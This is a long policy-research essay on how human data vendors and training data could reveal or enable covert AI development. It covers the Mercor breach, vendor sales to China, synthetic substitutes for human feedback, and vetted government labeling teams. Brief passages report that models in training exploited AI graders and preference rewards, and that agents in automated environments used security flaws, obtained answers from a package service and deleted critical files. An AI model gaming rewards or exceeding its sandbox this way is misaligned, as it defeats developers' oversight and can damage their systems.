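In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Reuters soon reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Rival developers worried about "strategic and technical leakage," according to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, which summarizes the Reuters report. Other developers reportedly stopped working with Scale.

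Leaving an experienced vendor is expensive because the developer has to teach a new one what it wants. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded, in a passage Dagher quotes, that the main bottleneck is "maintaining quality while scaling." Google's decision is therefore good evidence that it thought Scale's knowledge could help Meta, although it does not show that Scale passed anything on.

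Google may have had other reasons. It would not have wanted its payments to benefit a competitor, and that same month Business Insider found that Scale had left confidential client manuals open to outsiders. Scale's quality may also have been a problem. Moneyoval, a minor news site, reports that a Meta AI group turned to Surge and Mercor for better data despite Meta's large stake in Scale.

Developers don't seem to mind sharing a vendor with their rivals as long as none of them owns a large part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all used Mercor, even though experience with one client can help a vendor serve another. Foody presents this as an advantage of Mercor's serving both AI developers and ordinary businesses: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

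### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner. TeamPCP used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched any computer that ran them for passwords and access keys and sent these to the attackers.

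The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. Programmers download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times every 40 minutes on average, though many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. It said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it.

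Lapsus$, an older extortion group, then said it had Mercor's data and began auctioning it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims. It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, though security researchers thought the group was working with TeamPCP.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Status |
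|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely | WIRED | Widely reported, but Meta did not comment |
| Hackers took about four terabytes of data | Lapsus$ | Not validated by Mercor as of early April |
| The data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Hackers and court filings | Unconfirmed |
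| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft | A class action lawsuit | Allegation |
| The hackers obtained clients' datasets and details of secret projects | Reports circulating online | Unconfirmed |

Press accounts disagreed about whether Mercor had confirmed the four-terabyte figure. The Next Web wrote on April 4 that Mercor had found that the breach exposed about four terabytes. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the figure or confirmed the full scope of any exposed data.

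If the hackers' breakdown is right, nearly three-quarters of the data was interview videos and identity documents. A rival developer would learn little about training methods from these, but a foreign intelligence service would get the names and faces of people who train frontier models. Clients' plans would more likely be in the staff's messages. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include data from Slack and an internal request-tracking system, as well as two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A few samples can't show how much data the group had, or whether that data included anything important about a client.

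Mercor may also hold secrets from outside the AI industry. Most of its contractors used to work in secretive businesses such as law firms and investment banks, and some still do, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Foody said the company tries to stop them from sharing their employers' confidential information.

OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic made no public comment on its exposure, though The Next Web reported that it was also investigating. Meta's pause suggests that it took the risk to its methods seriously, but it may also have wanted to keep its remaining data off a compromised system.

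Lisa Gill, a Hawaii resident, sued Mercor in federal court in California on April 1. She argues that Mercor relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it properly and failed to protect people's personal information, and she seeks to represent everyone affected. Her suit concerns identity theft and fraud rather than the developers' secrets.

Meta had still not resumed work by late July, according to 茄子. Mercor kept growing despite the breach. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was telling investors in July that it already had an offer valuing it at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach. That month, The Information obtained a financial document showing how heavily Mercor depended on model developers. Mercor's fundraising material named some of its other customers, including the financial firms Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp. Investors therefore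 see some of the same information as vendor staff.

ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the US government should help data vendors with security, much as the National Security Agency already helps defense contractors. Under an agreement, better security would also make it harder for other governments to learn about a covert program by hacking its vendor.

### Job advertisements

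Job advertisements are public, so a verifier can read them without anyone's cooperation. Vendors post thousands of advertisements that list the profession, the pay and sometimes the language, but usually not the client. Developers name themselves in their own advertisements. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied openings at six companies. DeepSeek was hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was looking for someone to buy computing capacity. Some of Z.ai's openings listed government institutions and state-owned companies among its target customers.

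In one advertisement, Seed, the AI research group at TikTok's owner ByteDance, sought an "AI heterogeneous computing optimization expert" and gave priority to people who knew how to make AI systems run well on Ascend or Cambricon chips, two Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's. Few engineers have this specialty. If ByteDance had declared only Nvidia chips under an agreement, inspectors would have good reason to ask whether it had others.

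The advertisement has several possible innocent explanations. It covered both training models and running finished ones, and ByteDance might want Chinese chips only to answer users' questions. It might also be testing them in case the United States further restricts Nvidia's sales. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pretrain large ones. The advertisement also doesn't give the number of chips or show whether anyone got the job.

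Suppose inspectors think there is a 2 percent chance that a company is secretly training a large model on undeclared Chinese chips. If a company doing so would be three times as likely to post such an advertisement as one that wasn't, the advertisement raises the odds from 2:98 to 6:98, which is still only about a 6 percent chance. That might justify a question or a request for records, but not an accusation.

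Vendors' advertisements are more ambiguous because the client is unknown. An advertisement for virologists might mean that a developer is teaching a model to design pathogens, or testing whether the model refuses to help with them. A request for speakers of a rare language may point to a particular country, but large developers try to cover many languages. A security clearance requirement suggests government work, which may be openly acknowledged, since American vendors already supply the Pentagon.

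Sudden changes in hiring are hard to interpret too. When Musen, the Instagram tagging project, ended, an outsider could have thought a training program had ended, but the same work continued under another name. A company that wanted to avoid attention could also recruit by invitation without advertising.

### Sales to Chinese developers

American vendors already work for Chinese developers, so some Americans hold records of Chinese training projects. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, by Куликова, reports that in December 2026 Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. That would be less than $28 million a year if Mercor reached the $2.8 billion a year it expected by the end of 2026. The company seems to want more of this business. Osawa cites two people with knowledge of its plan for an Asian office, who say the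 office would seek Chinese clients.

The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Forbes. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it is right, Mercor has less than 6 percent of the market. A separate ChinaTalk investigation in November connected nine vendors with Chinese developers, including Surge, Turing and Invisible. The strength of the evidence varied by vendor, according to EconoTimes. Data ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba training environments for software engineering.

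The research firm SemiAnalysis believes Surge sold training environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, Surge's staff knew something about what both models would be good at.

The founders of two competitors, Scale and the smaller Micro1, have criticized Mercor's sales to China. Foody rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both critics have a commercial interest in the dispute, because any developer that left Mercor would need another vendor.

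Washington has so far responded mostly with warnings and proposals. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said in August that vendors should have to choose between government contracts and working for companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military, according to King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times replied in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) that China accounted for only about 2 percent of one American vendor's revenue in the second quarter.

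Existing American rules don't cover most of these sales. The Justice Department restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its regulation excludes most training data because that data does not relate to an individual. Dagher proposes a new rule that would bar direct sales to listed Chinese developers. For other buyers, vendors would have to establish who really owns the customer and what it will train with the data. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk doubts that such controls can work as well as chip controls, because people create the data and anyone can pay them. Dagher replies that vendors have only a few large customers, which makes their sales easier to police than most.

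China is also considering controls. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting exports of important training data. Such a rule could limit what Chinese developers send abroad when they ask a vendor to fix a weakness in a model, but it would not stop them from buying American data.

### Foreign nationals as witnesses

If two-thirds of the $500 million went to contractors at $85 an hour, it would pay for nearly 2,000 full-time jobs, or about 3,900 half-time ones. The real number is probably lower, because vendors sell some ready-made datasets to several buyers, and the people who wrote those datasets weren't working specifically for a Chinese client. Many of the contractors live outside China, where the Chinese government would find it harder to watch or punish them than its own citizens.

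Most contractors would not know who the client was. Vendor staff would, and an American court or regulator could demand the vendor's records. If China were hiding part of a program but still bought custom data from an American vendor, a few employees in San Francisco might have the specifications for that data. Information about an American developer's work could likewise reach contractors its vendor hires in Asia or Africa, though they usually see only their own tasks. The staff of Mercor's planned Asian office could learn more if they had access to American clients' projects.

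A careful government would avoid giving foreigners this view of its program. It could buy ready-made data, which reveals far less to the seller than a custom order does, or buy through a company with no visible connection to the state. Dagher's requirement to identify the real customer would make using such a company riskier. A complete ban on sales to Chinese developers could slow their progress, but it would leave American vendors with no new Chinese orders for a verifier to examine.

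## How far can machines replace human feedback?

A government that didn't trust vendors with its secrets could try to do without human feedback. Machines can grade most tasks that have a checkable answer, and they create much of the practice material for several leading Chinese models. People still supply the questions, documents and principles that these methods start from, and judge work that no program can check. DeepSeek has published some of the most detailed evidence, describing both a model that learned to reason without human examples and a more polished one trained with some.

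Developers use six main substitutes for contractors, and each leaves some work for people:

| Substitute | Human work it removes | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Comparing and grading answers | Writing principles or rubrics, and checking the AI judge |
| Verifiable rewards | Grading answers and writing out the reasoning | Questions with known answers, and tests for code |
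| Synthetic examples | Writing prompts and answers | Source documents and a few sample tasks |
| Distillation | Writing answers and demonstrations | Whatever people did to train the other model |
| Logs of ordinary users | Inventing realistic requests | The users, and often someone to judge the replies |
| Environments built by AI | Building simulated workplaces and tests | Real software, real work sessions and reports of failures |

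### AI feedback

In AI feedback, a model does the contractor's job of judging answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early version from 2022. As Chalkidis describes the idea, developers prompt a model to answer according to a set of written objectives, then train it to prefer those answers to unfiltered ones. People write the objectives but don't have to rate each answer.

DeepSeek used AI comparisons to train R1, the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote its own answer to each question and then compared two other answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because AI judges can favor whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a reward model on them. At five minutes a pair, contractors could have done the same work in 5,500 hours, less than three years of full-time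 work for one person. AI feedback saved DeepSeek some money and time, but it didn't replace a large workforce.

For its V4 models, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model trained on human comparisons. The language model itself grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this worked better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations." DeepSeek doesn't give the size of that set or compare it with a larger one.

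In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared preference data from people and from machines at equal cost, training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind. A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30 and a synthetic one about a cent, so $400 bought 307 human comparisons or about 39,000 synthetic ones. For the synthetic data, a small model wrote the conversations and two possible answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which was better.

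On general helpfulness, the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of its benefit. The human data made little difference until the budget reached $13,000, when it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarizing, it never matched the best synthetic result. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference answer 41 percent of the time before training and 20 percent after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to get back to where it started. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources rarely did better than spending it all on the better one.

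Another AI model scored these results, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the model that labeled the synthetic data. Two of the study's authors checked its judgments on 50 pairs of answers for each task and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The human data also came from existing public datasets, so the results are weak evidence about custom work from lawyers or physicists. And the model that wrote the synthetic conversations was a version of Tülu 3, whose training had drawn on human work that the cost of a cent per comparison doesn't include.

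### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward replaces the human grader with a program. For a math question, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that developers had commonly shown models both the right answer and the steps leading to it, which took a lot of human-annotated data. In reinforcement learning, the model finds the steps by trial and error.

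DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the words in an answer more probable, and a negative one less probable. Suppose the model gives 16 answers, of which 4 are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so training would raise its probability more strongly. If all 16 were right or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing. Developers therefore need questions near the limit of the model's ability, and they ask contractors for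 the same kind of question when they buy stumpers.

This replaces a great deal of human grading. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million answers in total. If a person took five minutes to grade each answer, grading them all would take about 444,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 222 people.

People wrote most of DeepSeek's questions, though usually for other purposes. DeepSeek used 26,000 math questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by software. It also took 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For more than 7,000 contest problems without public test cases, an AI model wrote the tests. DeepSeek checked these tests against contestants' old submissions, keeping only those that accepted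 correct programs and caught faulty ones. A covert AI project could collect the same kinds of material from the internet without hiring or alerting anyone.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of this training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It later tested V4 on proofs written in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step, so some work that once needed an expert grader no longer does. Essays are harder to grade automatically. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a reliable reward for writing is difficult to construct, and that a model in training can learn to exploit an AI grader.

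### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning on examples first. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. But the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

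R1 was meant to fix these problems. DeepSeek went back to the same pretrained model and added four stages, saving a version after each:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Where people entered |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | They had written most of the questions, but no examples of reasoning |
| First examples (Dev1) | Thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to read naturally | Annotators rewrote some, and checked the rest after a model had rewritten them |
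| First reinforcement learning (Dev2) | Verifiable rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language | DeepSeek describes no new human work |
| Wider examples (Dev3) | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Annotators checked reasoning that a model had added to some of the others |
| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | Verifiable rewards, AI preference judgments and safety labels | People wrote the safety guidelines, but DeepSeek doesn't say who applied them to 106,000 answers |

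Annotators mattered most at the start. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, and a language model imitated their versions to rewrite the rest. DeepSeek describes the motive as "primarily product-driven," because users like reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. The 200,000 other examples included some that DeepSeek had already used to train V3, so R1 also benefited from earlier human work.

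| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

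The lack of human examples barely hurt R1-Zero in mathematics, and it had the best science score of all five versions. It did poorly at following instructions, where training on a few thousand rewritten solutions raised the score from 46.6 to 71.7 in Dev1. Dev1 scored lower in math, but it had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own, so the drop doesn't show that those examples were harmful.

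The largest gain in preferred answers came in the final stage, when AI judgments supplied the preference signal. AlpacaEval also uses an AI judge, so real users may have noticed a smaller improvement. Each stage changed several things at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of the annotators. DeepSeek used the preference reward for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit it in longer runs.

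DeepSeek doesn't report the annotators' hours, but they could have been modest. If 5,000 solutions took half an hour each to rewrite or check, and all 200,000 other examples took five minutes each, the total would be about 19,200 hours, or just under ten people working full-time for a year. This estimate excludes the safety labels and the work that went into V3.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model it was built on. The $294,000 is almost exactly $2 for each of the 147,000 GPU hours DeepSeek used, so it probably covers computing and not annotators' pay.

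### Synthetic examples

Training with verifiable rewards requires a supply of questions, and models can now write those too. *KARL* (2026), a paper on an agent that answers questions from large document collections, describes a typical procedure. People provide only the documents and a few sample questions, which a model uses to write new questions with answers. A second program removes near-duplicates. Several copies of a solver then attempt each remaining question, and the developers use the success rate to decide which questions to keep. Another model checks the quality of the questions they keep.

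Better-written training problems measurably improve a model's results. In *Autodata* (2026), an AI agent wrote problems and grading rubrics for a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger model graded the small model's answers. Training on 1,300 examples raised the small model's score on a hard test from 0.366 to 0.632, while examples from a simpler method of generating problems raised it only to 0.500. The agent also wrote the hard test, which may have favored the model trained on its problems. But that model also scored higher on a test made with the simpler method, 0.774 to 0.727.

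*QUEST* (2026) trained a research agent entirely on synthetic tasks but used people to judge the results. Four annotators ranked reports on 100 topics from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) without knowing which system had written them. The commercial agents from OpenAI and Google averaged 1.83 and 2.09, QUEST 2.29 and Alibaba's Tongyi 3.79. QUEST therefore came close to Google's agent without human-written tasks, though that agent was running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the company's faster, cheaper models.

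### Distillation

In the simplest form of distillation, one model (the teacher) writes answers and another (the student) learns to imitate them. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a teacher that did an annotator's whole job. It explored six test websites, including a forum and an online shop, as 250 invented users. It then wrote 3,000 tasks and attempted them, and another model kept the 2,322 attempts that succeeded. Adding more attempts of this kind brought diminishing returns, so further progress may depend on a wider range of websites.

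DeepSeek distills from its own models. For V4 it first trained more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them in a single student. The student writes an answer, and at each word training compares its probabilities for the next word with those of the relevant specialist:

divergence = sum of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the student's probability for a possible next word, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the student gives each a 50 percent chance while the teacher gives them 90 and 10 percent. The divergence is then 0.51. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, which brings the divergence closer to zero. The student gets a correction at every word, whereas a reward would give it one score for the whole answer. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026,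 had more than 40 teachers.

This method requires the teacher's full set of probabilities, which DeepSeek had because it owned the teachers. A company copying a rival's chatbot usually sees only the finished text, and the rival can close its account. Developers can't withdraw open models once people have downloaded them. A covert program could use these models as teachers or as a starting point without asking their developers.

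Distillation also passes on the work of earlier contractors. If they taught the teacher model to structure a legal memo or refuse a dangerous request, a student model can learn to do the same from its answers, without the student's developer having to hire them. Distillation can also be accidental. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained a large number of answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them deliberately. R1-Zero was built on V3's base model, so even a model with no human examples of reasoning in its post-training may have learned indirectly from the work of OpenAI's contractors.

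### Logs of ordinary users

The developer of a popular chatbot gets millions of realistic requests for free. Some of the questions used to build R1's preference data came from users who had agreed to share them. Logs can also record whether a user accepted an answer, asked again or complained, but they rarely contain the answer the user should have received, so a person or a model still has to supply it. User logs can therefore create work for contractors as well as replace it. OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, pays contractors to read conversations with ChatGPT and judge possible replies.

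It is difficult to tell how much developers rely on user data. DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to collect prompts, uploaded files and feedback, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for explaining which of its products supply training data.

A covert program would have no public users, but it could still record its own staff at work, as DeepSeek does with employees who volunteer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes employees and outside partners who used the newest model in their daily jobs and sent back records of their sessions. Employees also submitted many examples of failures. A covert program with a few hundred programmers could collect similar records without a vendor, although its staff would ask the model for a narrower range of things than the public does.

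### Environments built by AI

DeepSeek turned those sessions into training environments. For office work, its software analyzed the programs in the records and built imitations that accepted the same commands and returned the same kinds of results. It then recreated situations in which the model had failed so that the model could train on them.

For programming, DeepSeek created tasks from work sessions and popular public GitHub projects. One AI agent checks whether a project can run in an isolated container and whether software can test the result. It then picks a starting point and designs a task. A second agent prepares the container and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek also trains the model to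 write better tasks by rewarding it when they are difficult and correct. Mercor's simulated companies, by contrast, took teams of professionals days to build.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 54.4 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 37.7 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (expert science) | 7.0 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
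| ExploitGym (hacking) | 1.8 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 |

DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training to better synthetic data and environments rather than to new algorithms, which it deliberately avoided. This doesn't show whether more human data would also have helped. V4.1-Flash also had a new, larger pretrained base, which must explain part of its lead over V4-Flash.

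Other Chinese developers seem to work similarly. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviewed technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, LongCat and MiniMax M2, and concluded that synthetic data is central to their agent training. None of these developers released the data or described in detail how they made it. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash in both real and synthetic environments. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that training on programming tasks also improved the model's mathematics, general reasoning and use of other tools. If this holds widely, training a model on tasks that software can check could also improve it somewhat in fields where software can't check the work.

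Automatic environments need close supervision because models find ways around the task. Some of DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and obtained answers from a service that distributes software packages. Others deleted critical files. DeepSeek tightened its software restrictions and counted each crash an agent caused as a failed attempt. This work calls for security engineers on the developer's own staff rather than contractors.

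### Why developers still buy human data

Mercor's sales have kept growing, and its customers include the developers with the best models. Developers would have stopped hiring contractors if machines could fully replace them at a hundredth of the price.

Chinese developers may also depend on people more than their reports suggest. If SemiAnalysis is right about Surge's sales to Moonshot, purchased environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to one of the models in the *Mock Worlds* review. DeepSeek's publications don't rule out similar purchases. The company says it licenses some data from other companies, but Stanford CRFM gave it zero for disclosing where it gets new human-made data, what instructions the workers follow and how they are paid. The leading American developers are no more open, and they disclose less about human feedback in their recent documents than they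 did in their early ones.

The best-supported explanation for the spending is that labs need people for work that software can't check. When DeepSeek trained R1, it used human annotation for tasks without a reliable reward. Vendors have also recently been recruiting lawyers, bankers and consultants to write rubrics for such work, which fits this explanation.

Human work may also provide the final gains, after synthetic data has stopped helping. Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern for two small models on one task, but not for the third model or on summarizing. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash trails the largest models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. It attributes differences in knowledge mainly to pretraining, though the gap could also come from a lack of expert contractors. The gap is also closing without an obvious increase in human work. V4.1-Flash scored 31.2 on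 Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 12.4 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an older model with about three times as many parameters.

Another possibility is that developers could manage without contractors but would take longer. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of AI services a year, and a new model would raise sales by 20 percent. If human data lets the company release the model a month earlier, it gains about $330 million in sales. The gain from three months would equal a data budget of $1 billion a year. Such a company would buy human data even if its engineers could eventually build a synthetic replacement. This explanation is plausible, but there is no public measurement of how much time the data saves.

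Automation can also make each hour of human work more valuable. A contractor who compares two answers produces one judgment, but a contractor who spends five hours writing a rubric lets a model grade thousands of attempts. Developers might therefore spend more on human work as they automate.

All four explanations are compatible with a strong model that uses very little new human work. A purchase shows that the data was worth its price to the buyer, who might still have managed without it. Training two frontier models that differ only in whether they use newly bought human data would settle the question, but no leading developer seems to have published such a test.

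### A product and a research tool

A commercial assistant has to please millions of people in many languages and fields. Most of what R1-Zero lacked, such as readable reasoning and pleasant answers, matters much more to those customers than to a government laboratory. A covert program might want a model for a single purpose, in which case its need for human feedback depends on whether software can check the results.

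Hacking is well suited to training without human feedback, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. V4.1-Flash scored 88.1 percent on CyberGym, a security benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5, but fell far behind it on ExploitGym. Pathogen design is at the other extreme, because a program can check only some of the steps. Confirming that a design works takes laboratory experiments, which neither contractors nor an AI judge can replace.

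AI research falls in between. Much of it is programming, and software can measure whether a change makes a small model learn faster. V4.1-Flash already matches Opus 5 on DeepSWE, so a program using DeepSeek's methods could probably train a capable research assistant with few or no contractors. The assistant would still need to follow instructions, which R1-Zero did badly, but DeepSeek greatly improved this with a few thousand examples.

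Choosing which experiments to run is harder to teach. Scher notes that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so a reliable reward for good research judgment would require a lot of computing. Only experienced AI researchers, not ordinary contractors, could supply that judgment, and Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of these researchers worldwide. A covert program would need some of them on its staff anyway.

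Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A government that broke the agreement could then start from an existing model, including one that anyone can download. The contractors who helped train that model would have finished their work years earlier, on a lawful project, and would have nothing to report about the secret project.

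## Could a small vetted workforce do the rest?

A small vetted workforce could probably do the rest for a narrow system. Roughly 10 to 125 people working full-time for a year should be able to do the human work behind an AI research assistant or a military language model. A consumer chatbot would take at least a couple of hundred people. The US government already pays for groups of this size, and much about them is public because agencies announce contracts and vendors advertise jobs even when the work is secret.

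### Labeling images for American intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite and aerial images for the US government. In 2022 it took over Project Maven, whose images Google had once sent to crowdworkers who did not know what the images were for. Two years later, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a contract to label data for Maven and other programs, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. The work is mainly for computer vision, teaching software to find, classify and track objects in images, but includes some language processing.

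Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup that handles classified data, won the contract in September 2025. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports a three-year base period with an option for four more years. NGA officials call it the US government's largest AI labeling project to date, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

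The workforce is small for such a large sum. Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* reported that Enabled Intelligence had more than 130 employees in November 2025, after doubling its staff in the last week of October and again by early November. That implies it had about 33 people before. Fairfax County Economic Development Authority's *How Enabled Intelligence and Melwood Are Redefining Talent Strategy* (2026) reported 110 employees in April 2026 and projected more than 200 within two years. By October 2026 the company had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). The April figure may leave out some groups that the other two include. It is also unclear how many staff hold security clearances.

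Spread evenly over seven years, $708 million is $101 million a year, or about $674,000 for each of the 150 employees, which is more than annotation costs. The $708 million is a ceiling that NGA may never reach, and partners such as BAE Systems will receive part of whatever it spends. If each annotator cost $150,000 a year, including a secure office, $101 million a year would pay for about 670 people.

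Enabled does all its labeling in-house. Some recruits come through a one-week boot camp and a paid internship, and annotators complete training in geospatial analysis. About 60 percent of the staff are neurodivergent, and the company employs a coach who specializes in working with people on the autism spectrum. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, claims that the company delivers only work that is at least 95 percent accurate, and he puts the industry figure at 60 to 70 percent. Kant obviously benefits from that comparison, though NGA did choose the company over larger rivals.

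Edwards (2026) reports in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that another company, Seekr, will build AI agents to speed up Enabled's labeling and quality checks. If the agents work, the contract may need fewer people than its value suggests.

NGA posted the full request for bids on a classified website, so the detailed requirements stayed secret. But anyone can learn the program's name, its maximum cost, the main companies involved, the location and size of the office, and some of what the staff label, including aircraft, coastlines and wildfire damage. Other companies know more. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) names Scale as a losing rival, and Scale had already worked on Maven for four years, so its former Maven staff could describe the work.

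### Scale's military writers

Scale's defense business is a closer precedent for training a language model. Its center in St. Louis, Missouri, has a team of 250 people, according to Missouri Partnership's *Scale AI is Helping Grow Missouri’s Tech Talent Pipeline*. Scale AI's *Scale STL* reports that the company hired more than 200 Missourians with no experience in AI and more than 50 geospatial analysts, many of whom it helped move from the military into technology. The company reports 100 million annotations of geospatial data for the Pentagon.

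Pay for the basic work is modest. Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024), a job advertisement, offered $18 to $24 an hour for eight-hour days. Applicants had to pass a background check and be willing and able to obtain a Secret clearance, so Scale was apparently prepared to hire people who did not yet have one.

Scale had begun adding language specialists by 2024. It advertised for its "first set of defense experts" in *Joint Staff Planning Expert*, seeking military planners to write and review text for fine-tuned language models. That November, DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) described the result, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that officials were trying out on classified networks for tasks such as combat planning. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* explains that the company trains such models with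 supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, using data from its own experts.

One of these teams appears to be small. Scale AI advertised for a *Gen AI Production Manager, Public Sector* to lead "20+ employees" in St. Louis who write and grade text for national security models. The manager would work on site at least 40 hours a week for a salary of $60,000 to $95,000, preferably with a Top Secret clearance. The advertisement calls the employees "military writers" but doesn't give their own clearance requirements. Scale may have several such teams, so 20 is a minimum for the total.

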